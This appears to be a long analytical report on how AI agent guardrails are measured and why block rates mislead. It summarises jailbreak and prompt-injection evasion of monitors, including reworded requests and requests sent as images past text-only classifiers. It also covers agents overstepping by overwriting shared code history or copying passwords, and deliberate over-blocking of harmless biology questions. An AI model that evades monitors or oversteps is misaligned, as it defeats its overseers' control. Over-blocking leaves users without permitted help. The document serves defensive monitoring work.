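*Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* tested Llama Guard 3 Vision, from Meta's Llama Guard family of safety classifiers, on the text of unsafe instructions to a simulated household robot. The researchers disguised the instructions in five ways. The classifier caught about 85% of those that an attacking model had refined over several rounds (an attack called RoboPAIR), but only 33% of those that a model had reworded to sound innocent.

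Another classifier, EMBGuard, had the opposite weakness, catching 35% of the RoboPAIR instructions and 65% of the reworded ones. Neither guardrail has a single detection rate, and which attack is harder to catch depends on the guardrail. The block rate can also fall because attackers change tactics. If everyone who attacked an agent behind Llama Guard 3 Vision switched from RoboPAIR to innocent wording, correct blocks would fall by more than half, even though the number of attacks stayed the same.

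Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, tested how well language models judge agents' actions. The measure was AUC, the probability that a judge gives a randomly chosen violation a higher risk score than a randomly chosen permitted action. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. On 60 hand-picked tool calls, three judges with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters scored 0.92, 0.98 and 0.998. On 132 instructions from AgentDojo, where the violations were the goals of prompt injections, 23 judges scored between 0.660 and 0.858.

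The AgentDojo items were bare instructions, without the conversation or document they came from. This makes them hard to classify, because an injected instruction to send an email can look just like a user's. Ray tested the effect of this missing information with 123 pairs of cases. The two cases in each pair had the same action and text, and differed only in whether the instruction came from the user or from a tool's output. Under his policy, only the user could authorise an action. The 7-billion-parameter judge gave the unauthorised case the higher risk score in 116 pairs. The 3-billion-parameter judge did so in 15 and gave equal scores in the other 108, and a judge with half a billion parameters gave equal scores in every pair. A guardrail therefore needs information about where an instruction came from and a model capable enough to use it.

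Operators still can't predict a block rate from AUC alone, because it also depends on the threshold. Ray set thresholds intended to miss at most 10% of violations. The 7-billion-parameter judge then wrongly blocked 3% of permitted actions on the hand-picked calls, while a different judge, Gemma-2-9B, wrongly blocked 78% on AgentDojo. When he lowered the target to 5%, all 23 judges had to block everything on AgentDojo. Its 35 violations were too few to set a more precise threshold, and a test that small can make a guardrail look far stricter than it needs to be.

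Block rates also depend on what the attacker knows. Pal and colleagues had several language models attack Uber's guardrail over multiple turns. The guardrail stopped more than 90% of the attacks in most conditions, but just over 85% when the most capable attacker had the exact list of permitted requests. The attacking models refused to take part between 17% and 71% of the time on the first turn, so a determined human might do better.

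### A guardrail that cannot see the request

*0%, 45%, or 99%* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) shows how a guardrail can have a block rate of zero whatever people send. The researchers gave two text-only guardrails, WildGuard and Llama Guard 3, 100 harmful requests as ordinary text. They then turned the same requests into images, so the only remaining text was a request to answer the question in the image. They did the same with 100 ordinary harmless requests and 100 harmless ones that looked suspicious. The blocks were as follows, with the figures for harmless text calculated from the differences in the paper.

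| Guardrail | Harmful, as text | Ordinary harmless, as text | Suspicious-looking harmless, as text | All 300, as images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 100 | 13 | 78 | 0 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 81 | 1 | 10 | 0 |

Neither guardrail accepts images, so neither received any of the 300 requests in the last column. Both f and s are therefore zero for images, and as with any guardrail where the two are equal, the block rate gives no information about the traffic. Someone who tested only harmless images would correctly conclude that f is zero and might take it as a good sign. Even without an attacker, the block rate would fall if customers started sending screenshots instead of typing, and it would look as if they had become better behaved.

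A third guardrail, which does accept images, blocked 99 of the 100 harmful requests in either form.

In tests on text, WildGuard blocked six times as many suspicious-looking harmless requests as ordinary ones. This result is of little use to an operator who doesn't know what proportion of live traffic each type makes up.

The missing blocks were easy to overlook because the model behind the guardrail also refused requests. In one set-up with harmful images, 91 of 100 responses were refusals, but none came from the text-only guardrail. Zhang and colleagues could tell the two sources apart because a guardrail block replaces the model's response with a fixed sentence, which they counted by exact match. When they disguised harmful requests as programming or logic problems and sent them as text, WildGuard blocked 28 to 30 out of 100 and the model refused another 34 to 44. Counting all these refusals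 as guardrail blocks would more than double WildGuard's measured detection rate.

In the same experiment, WildGuard blocked 98 out of 100 requests when the researchers gave it the plain versions of the disguised requests. A guardrail in operation wouldn't receive the plain version, because the attacker sends only the disguised one. The researchers found that several published testing programs don't distinguish between the two, so some detection rates in the literature may be much too high.

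### Blocking changes what the agent does next

Most of these tests use fixed items, so they can't capture how an agent reacts to a block, such as by retrying. To include these reactions, Ray ran the same agent through 949 AgentDojo episodes under each of three conditions.

| Condition | Tool calls blocked | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | 0% | 4.7% | 25.4% |
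| Guardrail with a 7-billion-parameter judge | 12% | 3.2% | 24.3% |
| Guardrail with a 3-billion-parameter judge | 78% | 0.4% | 18.0% |

With the same agent, tasks and attacks, one guardrail blocked more than six times as many calls as the other. Ray attributes the stricter guardrail's safety to over-blocking. The more lenient guardrail's effect on attacks was small enough to be due to chance.

He also compared each of 389 episodes with and without a guardrail. The stricter guardrail prevented 34 attacks that had succeeded without it, but 5 others succeeded only when it was running. The lenient one prevented 29, but 22 others succeeded only when it was running. Ray takes the attacks that succeeded only under a guardrail as proof that blocks change what the agent tries next. If he is right, the s and f from recorded actions can't fully predict the block rate once the guardrail starts enforcing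 its decisions.

### Moving from the test to live traffic

Test builders usually include far more forbidden items than an operator would expect to see, because rare events would take too long to measure. Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026) tried to correct for this in *StepShield*, a benchmark of recorded coding-agent sessions. In some sessions the agent goes rogue, for instance by copying passwords to an outside server. On 108 rogue and 108 clean sessions, their best detector, a language model that judged each step, caught 95.4% of the rogue sessions and raised false alarms in 5.6% of the clean ones. They then calculated that in a larger collection where 8.1% of sessions are rogue, 60% of the sessions it flagged would be rogue.

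If only 0.1% of sessions were rogue, the same s and f would give a precision of 1.7%, or about 59 false alarms for each correct one. The detector would raise an alarm in 5.7% of all sessions, down from 12.9% in the original calculation. Someone watching only this rate might be pleased by the drop, even though nearly every alarm was false.

The 60% precision is uncertain because the false-alarm rate behind it comes from only 108 clean sessions. Six of them raised false alarms, a rate of 5.6% with a 95% confidence interval of about 2.6% to 11.6%. With s unchanged, precision at an 8.1% rogue share could be anywhere from 42% to 76%. The clean sessions also had the same tasks as the rogue ones, so they may resemble rogue sessions more than everyday work would.

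*StepShield* also shows why the unit must be the same for s, f and the block rate. A detector made of 847 text patterns raised an alarm in 86% of rogue sessions, which sounds respectable. But more than three-quarters of those alarms came while the agent was still doing harmless work. Counted by session, they are correct detections. Counted by step, they are false alarms that happened to occur in a session that later went wrong. If this detector had blocked the steps it flagged, most of its "correct" blocks would have stopped legitimate actions. (It also raised an alarm in 78% of the clean sessions.)

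The 8.1% comes from the numbers of rogue and clean sessions that Felicia and colleagues chose, not from a count of live sessions. They call it realistic and even conservative because other studies report that agents fail in 24% to 82% of cases, but two of the studies they cite are benchmarks that deliberately give agents risky or harmful tasks. The share of forbidden items was also chosen in other tests. It was half the messages in PAGE's main comparison, and 38% to 53% of sessions in three collections that Yu and colleagues used, which they describe as dense in attacks compared with production traffic. A live agent's π could be far below any of these shares, or above them if the agent is as narrow as the booking agent in the earlier example, and testing on prepared items can't show which.

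A test's f can also be wrong for live traffic. Pal and colleagues report that Uber's guardrail had a false-block rate of 3.6% on PAGE and below 1% in production, and that it let through 4.7% of forbidden items on PAGE and below 2% in production. An operator who had used PAGE to predict false blocks in production would have expected more than three times as many as occurred. This fits the model comparison, in which the deployed model approved 99% of a random sample of legitimate production queries. PAGE contains different agents, and its messages are probably harder than most of what Uber's customers write.

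The production figures are less well documented than the benchmark's, and the paper doesn't give the number of decisions or the period they cover. They also seem to leave out prompts that are too long for the classifier, which Uber's system rejects before the classifier runs. These made up 2.1% of a sample of 23,738 production prompts. If most of those were legitimate, the wrongly rejected prompts alone would amount to more than twice the reported false-block rate.

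## What deployed agents report

Apart from Uber's, most published rates from live use come from coding agents, which read and edit a programmer's files and run commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives false-block rates for the company's employees. Vorwerck's *Running auto mode in production* (2026) reports how many of Gusto's sessions contained a denial. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

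Other companies publish how often a monitor flags activity without stopping it. Snowflake, a cloud data platform company, publishes this rate for the agents its employees use. SecurityBrief New Zealand describes a monitor that OpenAI runs on its own coding agents, and Techzine, an IT news site, covers Codenotary's monitoring product.

| Agent | Users | Unit | Period | Rate | Decisions reviewed? | Reported by |
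|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, auto mode | Anthropic employees | Tool calls | Not stated | 0.4% of harmless calls blocked | Method not stated | Anthropic |
| Claude Code, auto mode | Gusto employees | Sessions | Mid-May to August 2026 | About 10% had a denial | No review reported | Vorwerck |
| Codex, Auto-review | OpenAI employees | Requests to leave the sandbox | March 2026 | 0.9% denied | Compared with users' approvals | Trębacz and colleagues |
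| Codex, Auto-review | OpenAI employees | All actions | March 2026 | 0.07% denied | As above | Trębacz and colleagues |
| Customer-facing agents | Uber's customers | Messages | Not stated | Under 1% of legitimate messages blocked | Unclear | Pal and colleagues |
| Internal agents | Snowflake employees | Trajectories (records of an agent's steps) | Not stated | Under 0.2% flagged | No review reported | Snowflake |
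| Internal coding agents | OpenAI employees | Conversations | Five months | Under 0.01% raised a moderate alert | Staff reviewed the alerts | SecurityBrief New Zealand |
| Agents monitored by Codenotary | Business customers | Interactions | Not stated | About 7% raised a detection | No review reported | Techzine |

The rate for OpenAI's monitor is an upper limit, calculated from about 1,000 alerts in "tens of millions" of recorded sessions. Many of those alerts came from employees deliberately testing the system.

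### Why the rows cannot be ranked

The two Codex rows describe the same decisions. Codex normally works in a sandbox, a restricted environment where it can edit certain files and run local commands without asking. It needs permission to do anything outside the sandbox, such as connect to the internet, and in Auto-review mode a second AI agent decides whether to give it. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and ran without review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7, which is about 1% of the reviewed actions but only 0.07% of all actions. A company that loosened its sandbox would send fewer harmless actions to the reviewer, so the share of reviewed actions that are denied could rise even if the reviewer denied the same actions.

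The available figures don't show whether Codex or Claude Code blocks more often. Claude Code doesn't send file reads or ordinary edits to its classifier, and Anthropic doesn't say whether the 10,000 calls behind its 0.4% figure include them. If they do, the most comparable Codex figure is 0.07%, and Claude Code blocks about six times as often. If they don't, the most comparable Codex figure is 0.9%, and Codex blocks about twice as often.

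The rates are also based on different definitions of a mistake. Trębacz and colleagues compared the reviewer's decisions with requests that users had approved, so a denial counted as a mistake even if the user was wrong to approve the request. In an experiment that Anthropic commissioned, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks, and partway through each session a clearly dangerous command replaced one of the ordinary permission prompts. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. If OpenAI's employees also sometimes approve dangerous commands, some of the 0.9% were correct blocks.

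The rates in the rows that count flags depend heavily on what each company chose to flag. OpenAI's figure covers only alerts of at least moderate severity, while Codenotary's covers a much wider range of events. Codenotary's product monitors over three million interactions a day, so a 7% detection rate means about 210,000 detections daily. According to Techzine, these include leaked passwords and attempted prompt injections, but also breaches of company rules, runaway tasks, unusual retries and excessive use of tokens (the units of text that language models process). An agent stuck in a loop could therefore raise the rate without endangering anyone.

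Codenotary's own 7% figure is unaudited and isn't broken down into security, compliance and operational alerts. The company says most of the anomalies had nothing to do with malware or outside attacks. If each interaction raised at most one detection, malware and outside attacks would account for less than 3.5% of interactions, and possibly much less. Codenotary also sells the remedy for these events, which gives it a reason to define them broadly. For these reasons, the figure can't serve as a target for anyone's block rate.

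### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

In auto mode, many actions never reach the classifier. File reads and searches skip it because they can't change anything, and edits inside the project folder skip it because the user can review them later. Narrow permissions that the user has set, such as one to run a code formatter, still apply. Auto mode suspends broad permissions, such as one to run any Python script, because the commands that can do the most damage would otherwise bypass the classifier. The classifier checks everything else, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside tools and changes to files outside the project.

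The classifier is a language model that works in two stages. It first reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls and gives a one-word verdict, with instructions to err on the side of blocking. If the verdict is to allow the action, it runs. Otherwise the model receives the same text again, with an instruction to reason carefully before deciding. Only a block at this second stage stops the action.

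Anthropic tested the stages on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, 52 real actions in which the agent went beyond what the user wanted, and 1,000 artificial attempts to steal data.

| | Harmless calls blocked | Real dangerous actions missed | Artificial data theft missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The first stage alone would block 850 of every 10,000 harmless calls, while the full classifier blocks 40. A company that switched off the second stage would therefore get about 21 times as many false blocks from the same agent and users, though it would also catch more dangerous actions. The 17% miss rate is uncertain because it is based on only 52 real dangerous actions, and its 95% confidence interval is roughly 9% to 30%.

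In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user asks Claude to "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed code change, and Claude overwrites the history of the shared code. The request sounds a little like permission, but the user never asked for that. The same command would be legitimate if the user had explicitly asked for it, so two users who run identical commands can have different should-block shares.

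The classifier doesn't receive Claude's explanations or the results of its tool calls. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve an action, and the results because they may contain prompt injections. When the developers restored both, the classifier did worse on the overstepping actions. When they left out the user's messages along with the explanations and results, it missed the fewest dangerous actions of any version, but it blocked more actions that users had plainly requested.

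Settings also affect the false-block rate. By default, the classifier trusts only the code repository the user is working in. Until a company lists its own servers and cloud storage as trusted, the classifier may misclassify a routine upload to them as data theft. Anthropic doesn't report how the rate changes after a company lists them, and its employees' settings may be better than a new customer's.

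### What Gusto's 10% can show

Gusto's developer tools team calculated the 10% from its own session transcripts. Vorwerck, like Anthropic, takes it as evidence that the classifier is useful and doesn't slow down legitimate tasks. Auto mode's false-block rate can be used to test this claim.

If every action that the classifier checks has an independent 0.4% chance of a false block, about 10% of sessions with 26 such actions would contain at least one false block, even if nobody did anything dangerous. Sessions of that length are plausible. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found about four prompts in a typical session and an average of about 10 actions after each prompt, or about 40 actions in total.

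The 0.4% false-block rate may apply to all 40 tool calls in a session or only to those the classifier checks. If it applies to all of them, including reads and edits, false blocks alone would put a denial in about 15% of sessions, more than Gusto's entire rate. If it applies only to checked calls and the classifier checks half of the 40, the figure is about 8%. If auto mode checked as small a share as Codex does, about 7%, it would check about three calls per session, and the figure would be about 1%. False blocks could therefore explain all of Gusto's denials or only about a tenth of them.

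The calculation has other weak points. False blocks probably cluster in particular sessions, which would lower the share of sessions affected. The 0.4% comes from Anthropic's employees and an earlier version of the classifier. Anthropic has since given the classifier more information, such as whether a code repository is public. The session lengths come from Claude Code users in general between October 2025 and April 2026, and Gusto's engineers may work differently.

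Gusto's traffic to outside tools passes through a proxy with its own checks before auto mode judges it, so the proxy may remove some dangerous actions before they can affect Gusto's 10% rate. Vorwerck also doesn't say whether the 10% is a share of auto mode sessions only. If it is a share of all transcripts, including those in which the user had chosen another mode, the rate among auto mode sessions is higher.

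Reading a sample of the denials would settle most of this, but neither Vorwerck nor Anthropic reports that anyone did. Chad Kunsman, a Gusto engineer, told Vorwerck that the classifier was right when it stopped him. That is encouraging, but it is only one person's experience.

The evidence that auto mode catches dangerous actions in general is better. In the experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while the testers rejected only 13.6% of them. Anthropic also had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. People choose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and the percentages apply only to flagged sessions. Neither result shows what share of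 Gusto's denials were correct.

### Ordinary work that looks dangerous

Snowflake's detector checks an agent's whole sequence of requests, actions and results for signs that a user is directing the agent towards a cyberattack or other unauthorised activity. Human reviewers examined 610 flagged sessions from the company's own staff. They confirmed 21 as real detections, listed 2 as candidates, marked 26 as needing more context, and found that the other 561 were authorised engineering and security work.

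The detector flagged these sessions but didn't stop them. If it had, it would have interrupted about 27 authorised sessions for every confirmed violation. Its precision was at least 3.4%, and would be no more than 8% even if all 28 unresolved sessions turned out to be violations.

Most of the flagged sessions came from people doing routine parts of their jobs, such as reviewing defences, checking permissions and fixing faulty environments. An engineer who asks an agent which accounts can read a database produces much the same record as an intruder who asks the same question. Snowflake found that neither the technique used nor the model's confidence was a good substitute for knowing who had authorised the work.

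Snowflake cautions that the results don't measure accuracy in production. The detector selected the sessions, so they can't be used to count the violations it missed, and the company doesn't say how many sessions it screened to find the 610. The counts appear in the version of its article that was online on October 13, 2026. The version online a day later replaces them with the rate in the table, under 0.2% of about 18,000 trajectories a day, or at most about 36 flags a day. Combining this rate with the 3.4% wouldn't give a reliable estimate of how common violations are, because the detector may have changed between the two measurements.

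The later version of the article also compares two groups of employees. Over three weeks, Snowflake ran the detector on about 6,000 sessions from people whose job is to attack the company's own systems to find weaknesses. The detector initially found risky activity by all of them, but raised no alerts once it took their authorisation into account. In about 12,000 trajectories from ordinary engineers, it flagged three people. One case was a real problem, in which an agent had shut down a process for everyone in a shared workspace. The other two were false alarms, caused by software development that looked like someone mapping a network.

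This is the clearest evidence from deployed agents that a flag rate depends on who the users are. The size of the effect is unclear, because Snowflake doesn't say how many people were in each group. The comparison may also be uneven. The detector has a quick first stage and a second that considers context. The figure for the attackers comes from before their authorisation was considered, but Snowflake doesn't say at which stage it counted the three engineers.

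### Purpose

None of the companies in the table breaks its rate down by type of agent or by industry. The claim that an agent's purpose changes its block rate in live use is therefore mostly an inference from the arithmetic and from tests like Uber's.

Claude Fable 5, a model Anthropic released in June 2026, comes closest to a direct comparison. Its classifiers screen for requests about dangerous biology and cyberattacks, among other things. When a classifier flags a request, Anthropic passes the request to a less capable model, which it calls a fallback. Fable doesn't answer the request, so a fallback counts as a block, though the user usually still gets an answer.

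*Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports very different rates from two outside testers. Artificial Analysis recorded fallbacks on about 8% of the tasks in its general index, mostly science questions. Vals AI reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. The questions came from benchmarks rather than customers, but the same model and safeguards would presumably also block far more of a virology lab's requests than an accountant's.

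Companies whose agents don't write code have few figures from live use for comparison. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), software engineering made up nearly half of about a million tool calls that customers made through the company's API, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. Most published block rates also come from coding, and there is no reason to expect a travel-booking agent's rate to match them.

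The work an agent is used for can also change while the agent stays the same. Anthropic found that the share of Claude Code sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% between October 2025 and April 2026, while the share spent deploying and running software rose from 14% to 21%. Auto mode checks shell commands, which are more common in deployment, but not edits, which are common in fixing code. A company whose work shifted this way could therefore see more denials per session even if its users and guardrail stayed the same. This is an inference, since Anthropic doesn't publish denial rates for the two kinds of work.

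### Users

In Anthropic's study of autonomy, Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. Anthropic suggests that new users check each action before it happens and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

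As a team gains experience, a dashboard would therefore tend to show fewer rejected permission prompts and more interruptions, but neither change would mean that the agent had become safer or more dangerous. The study doesn't measure guardrail blocks, and part of the difference between new and experienced users may be due to which users stay. The analysis covers people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by early 2026 was an unusually heavy user from the start.

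Experience probably does affect the session block rate, because it affects how many actions the agent takes in a session. In Anthropic's study of expertise, each prompt from a novice led to about five actions and each prompt from an expert to about 12. If every session had four prompts and every action had a 0.4% chance of being falsely blocked, about 8% of novices' sessions and 17% of experts' would contain a false block. These percentages are calculated, and real experts may get fewer false blocks per action because they tell the agent more precisely what it may do.

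The people who use a given mode can also change. Anthropic's article on how it built auto mode reports that users approved 93% of permission prompts, compared with the later figure of 97%. Anthropic doesn't explain the difference, but it may be that some users had moved to auto mode, which left a different mix of people approving prompts by hand.

Auto mode's users have changed even more. Gusto's figure dates from before August 14, 2026, when Anthropic began making auto mode the default. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan by November 12. Its users now include people who never changed the setting as well as people who chose auto mode, so a rate from the earlier group may not fit the later one.

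An agent open to the public probably has a higher block rate than one that requires a login, since anonymous people can attack it without risking an account or a job. None of the companies in the table has published a comparison. The rates are a particularly poor guide for a public agent because nearly all of them come from employees, who are identifiable and have signed contracts.

### Risk profile

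Anthropic says it blocks more when the possible harm is greater. It launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, because the model could give real help to someone developing a biological weapon. Many of those queries came from students or patients with ordinary questions. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the same approach for cybersecurity. The company sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. It made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

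*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic retrained its biology classifier in August 2026 with more detailed rules about what is harmless, and that biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% in the company's tests. If the new classifier still catches everything it should, at least that share of the earlier fallbacks was unnecessary under the new rules. Anthropic had expected many such errors and accepted them to release the model sooner. It says it checked that the new classifier generally still fires on harmful content, but it doesn't give a detection rate.

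After researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks their technique in over 99% of cases. The company says the new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. A team that resumed using Fable 5 when it returned on July 1 may have seen more blocks than in June, though Anthropic doesn't say how many more.

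For the next version of the model, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that the newest cybersecurity safeguards produce 60% fewer false positives. This is partly because users may now search for software vulnerabilities, which the old policy didn't allow. The 60% therefore reflects both the policy change and any improvement in accuracy.

An agent's risk of being blocked also depends on what it reads. Anthropic tells users that Fable's checks cover files, search results and content from connected services, so text that the user never typed can trigger a block. An agent that searches the web gives the classifier more text to check than one that sees only the user's messages. We don't know how much this adds to the block rate.

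Auto mode's customers also set stricter rules for particular actions. Vorwerck reports that engineers at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, prohibit commands that delete whole folders. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, has configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Such rules should raise the block rate of agents that often try these actions, but neither company gives before-and-after figures. Most agents may seldom try them. In Anthropic's study of autonomy, only 0.8% of tool calls appeared to be irreversible, so a guardrail that blocked all of those calls and nothing else would have a block rate of 0.8%. Claude, not human reviewers, classified the calls.

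People may stop using auto mode for high-risk work, which can also lower its block rate. When Kunsman at Gusto works on production infrastructure, he switches to another mode and checks each tool call himself. The commands he rejects in these sessions, his most dangerous, therefore don't count as auto mode denials in Gusto's 10%.

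## How to set a baseline for one agent

Published advice differs on whether one threshold can serve every agent. Bhavsar wants the combined false-block rate of an agent's guardrails to stay below 2%, whatever the agent does. AWS's *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment* warns that generic thresholds lead to false alarms or missed detections because agents behave so differently. It recommends that operators choose measurements that suit each agent and record the usual values of those measurements.

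Both can be right because Bhavsar's ceiling applies only to false blocks. A wrong block annoys a customer just as much whether 1% or 20% of the other users are attackers, so a ceiling on f can be the same for many agents. The document assistant, support agent and booking agent in the earlier example all meet it, despite their different block rates. Someone who applied the 2% ceiling to the block rate itself would investigate the booking agent, which works well, and ignore the document assistant, whose blocks are mostly mistakes.

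The expected block rate has to be specific to the agent because it also depends on π. AWS's examples of useful measurements vary by agent, and include outgoing emails for a support agent and executed commands for a coding agent. AWS doesn't list block rates, but the same argument applies to them.

Even as a ceiling on errors, 2% doesn't suit every agent. Bhavsar gives no data to support it and doesn't state the unit. False blocks on 2% of requests would probably be acceptable for an agent that answers single questions. But an agent that makes 50 tool calls per task would need an f of about 0.04% per call to keep false blocks to 2% of harmless tasks, assuming independent errors. The acceptable rate also depends on the possible harm. Pal and colleagues say acceptable error rates depend on the application, and Anthropic accepted far more than 2% on biology questions when it launched Fable 5.

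*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a NIST report by Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), summarizes three workshops with more than 250 participants and a review of 87 papers. It lists "establishing performance baselines and thresholds" as a gap in current practice and how often to monitor as an open question. Participants wanted thresholds that would trigger a review, but the report doesn't propose any. It describes monitoring as largely specific to the use case, which favors AWS's position.

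*Recursive Governance* (2026) offers some support for careful calibration, though only from a simulation. A monitor compared the behavior of 17 agents with thresholds calibrated for each one, and it passed all ten healthy agents and flagged all seven whose behavior the researchers had altered. With thresholds from a different calibration method, three of the healthy agents exceeded theirs by more than 20%.

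The procedure below combines advice from vendors and researchers with ordinary statistics. None of these vendors or researchers reports a trial in which operators who followed the advice caught more problems than operators who didn't.

### Before launch

Suppose a broadband company is preparing a support agent for the public. The agent will answer questions, look up bills, reschedule engineers' visits and credit up to €50 to a customer's account.

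The company first writes down the agent's purpose, users and risk profile. For the risk profile, DataRobot's *How much guardrail does your AI agent need?* suggests asking what data the agent can access, what it can change or trigger, what authority it has, how reversible its actions are and how far a failure could spread. The broadband agent can read addresses and bills and change appointments and balances. The company can reverse a wrong credit, but it can't undo showing a customer's bill to a stranger. DataRobot's sample scheme would put this agent in the highest of three risk tiers because it makes financial transactions.

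The company can then predict a block rate with the formula b = πs + (1 − π)f. From old chats between customers and human staff, it estimates that 2% to 6% of requests will break the agent's policy (π). Tests of the guardrail suggest a detection rate (s) of about 90% and a false-block rate (f) between 0.5% and 2%. These estimates give a predicted block rate (b) between 2.3% and 7.3%.

Even this wide range is useful. If the guardrail blocks 15% of requests, the company knows something is wrong with either the guardrail or the assumptions behind the range. Without a prediction, staff might accept 15% as normal.

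The company also needs to decide what to count and under which configuration. It counts each user request once, however many checks block it, and counts tool calls separately. According to *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a literature review, defining a baseline means identifying what to compare current behavior with, such as a reference dataset or a validated period. The review adds that a formal specification can make these choices explicit, versioned and reproducible.

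In Uber's guardrail, Pal and colleagues record the policy version with every decision. Each deployed policy is a fixed copy, so when somebody edits an agent's list of permitted requests, the guardrail keeps using the old list until a reviewer approves a new version. The team can therefore trace any block rate to a particular version. This is harder for a company that rents its guardrail, because the vendor may update the classifier without changing the customer's settings.

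### Shadow mode and replay

In shadow mode, the company can measure how often the guardrail would block real users without stopping any of them. Uber starts each agent's guardrail this way and adds legitimate requests missing from the first list of permitted requests. Later versions also start in shadow mode, on a sample of live traffic, and the team looks at requests where the new version's decision differs from the active version's. If the new version does well, the team starts enforcing its decisions on a limited scale. If it causes problems, the team returns to the old one.

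Replay tools apply a guardrail to recorded traffic. Speakeasy's *Guardrails*, the documentation for a product that supervises AI agents, describes one. The operator writes a rule describing forbidden behavior in plain language, and a judge model applies it to recent sessions. The operator marks each result as correct, a false positive or a miss. The product saves these marks and can use them to score a reworded rule on the same sessions.

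This makes it quick to compare wordings, but an operator who keeps rewording the rule until the score is perfect may end up with a rule that works only on those sessions. Pal and colleagues avoid this by testing each change on examples that didn't prompt it. They also keep variants of the same attack together, so they never test a change on a variant of the attack that prompted it.

Shadow mode lets harmful requests through, which is a serious drawback for a risky agent. The broadband company therefore enforces the €50 limit in ordinary program code from the first day and runs only the language-model guardrail in shadow mode. DataRobot also recommends enforcing transaction limits outside the model.

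The rate in shadow mode can also differ from the rate under enforcement. Because nothing is actually blocked in shadow mode, the agent has no reason to retry or try something else, and conversations that a block would have cut short continue. The company should treat the shadow-mode rate as provisional and measure again once the guardrail starts blocking actions.

### Four weeks of traffic

AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* recommends collecting data on each agent for two to four weeks. Vectra AI's *Network anomaly detection explained* gives the same period for machine-learning systems that monitor computer networks and calls it common industry guidance. Neither reports comparing this period with others. A baseline should cover several complete weeks because weekday and weekend users often differ.

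The broadband company runs its guardrail in shadow mode for four weeks, with these results:

| Week | Requests | Would-be blocks | Raw rate | Rate after exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,200 | 86 | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 3,360 | 159 | 4.7% | 3.3% |
| 3 | 3,550 | 311 | 8.8% | 2.8% |
| 4 | 3,250 | 104 | 3.2% | 3.2% |
| Total | 13,360 | 660 | 4.9% | 3.0% |

In week 2, the company's own security team tested the agent with 60 requests, of which the guardrail would have blocked 50. The company removes these requests from the baseline because they don't show how customers use the agent.

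In week 3, one user sent 300 requests and caused 220 blocks, a third of the four-week total. Staff read the conversations and find that this person spent two evenings trying to see other customers' bills. It is less obvious whether to remove these requests, because a public agent will probably attract someone like this again. If the company keeps them, the baseline is 4.6%, which is so high that false blocks could later double and an ordinary month would still not exceed it. If the company deletes them without keeping a record of them, the next such user will look like something new.

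The company therefore sets the main baseline at 3.0%, excluding this user, and records separately that one heavy attacker appeared in four weeks. It could instead limit how many blocks each user contributes to the baseline. Pal and colleagues limit how many examples can come from one source when they build test sets from live traffic, so that no single person dominates.

The decision would be different if the user had been a reseller whose long order lists kept triggering a filter for personal data. The 220 blocks would then be the result of a fault in the guardrail, and excluding them would hide it. Staff should therefore read the requests before excluding them and document the reason for each exclusion. If they just remove the days with the highest rates, the baseline will be too low and ordinary days will look suspicious.

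### Splitting the rate

The block rate follows a weekly cycle. The guardrail blocked 3.0% of requests overall, but 2.6% on weekdays and 4.4% at weekends. A baseline from weekdays alone would make every weekend look like an attack.

Most of this difference comes from who is using the agent. The guardrail blocks about 1.5% of requests from logged-in customers and 6% from anonymous visitors. Anonymous visitors send about a quarter of the requests on weekdays but nearly two-thirds at weekends. If their share of all requests grew to half, the overall rate would rise to 3.75%, even if neither group behaved differently. The company can recognize such a change only if it has a separate baseline for each group.

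Splitting the rate by rule and by intervention point is also useful. A new fault in the rule for personal data could double that rule's rate but hardly change the overall rate. TrueFoundry's dashboard can group results by guardrail, user, application or team, and shows model inputs and outputs separately. Microsoft's four intervention points allow a finer split for an agent that uses tools.

Splitting the data too finely leaves too few blocks in each part. Five rules, four intervention points and two user groups would make 40 combinations, and the 390 remaining blocks would average fewer than ten each. The company could instead split the data by one factor at a time and look at combinations only when something seems wrong.

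### Reading blocked and allowed requests

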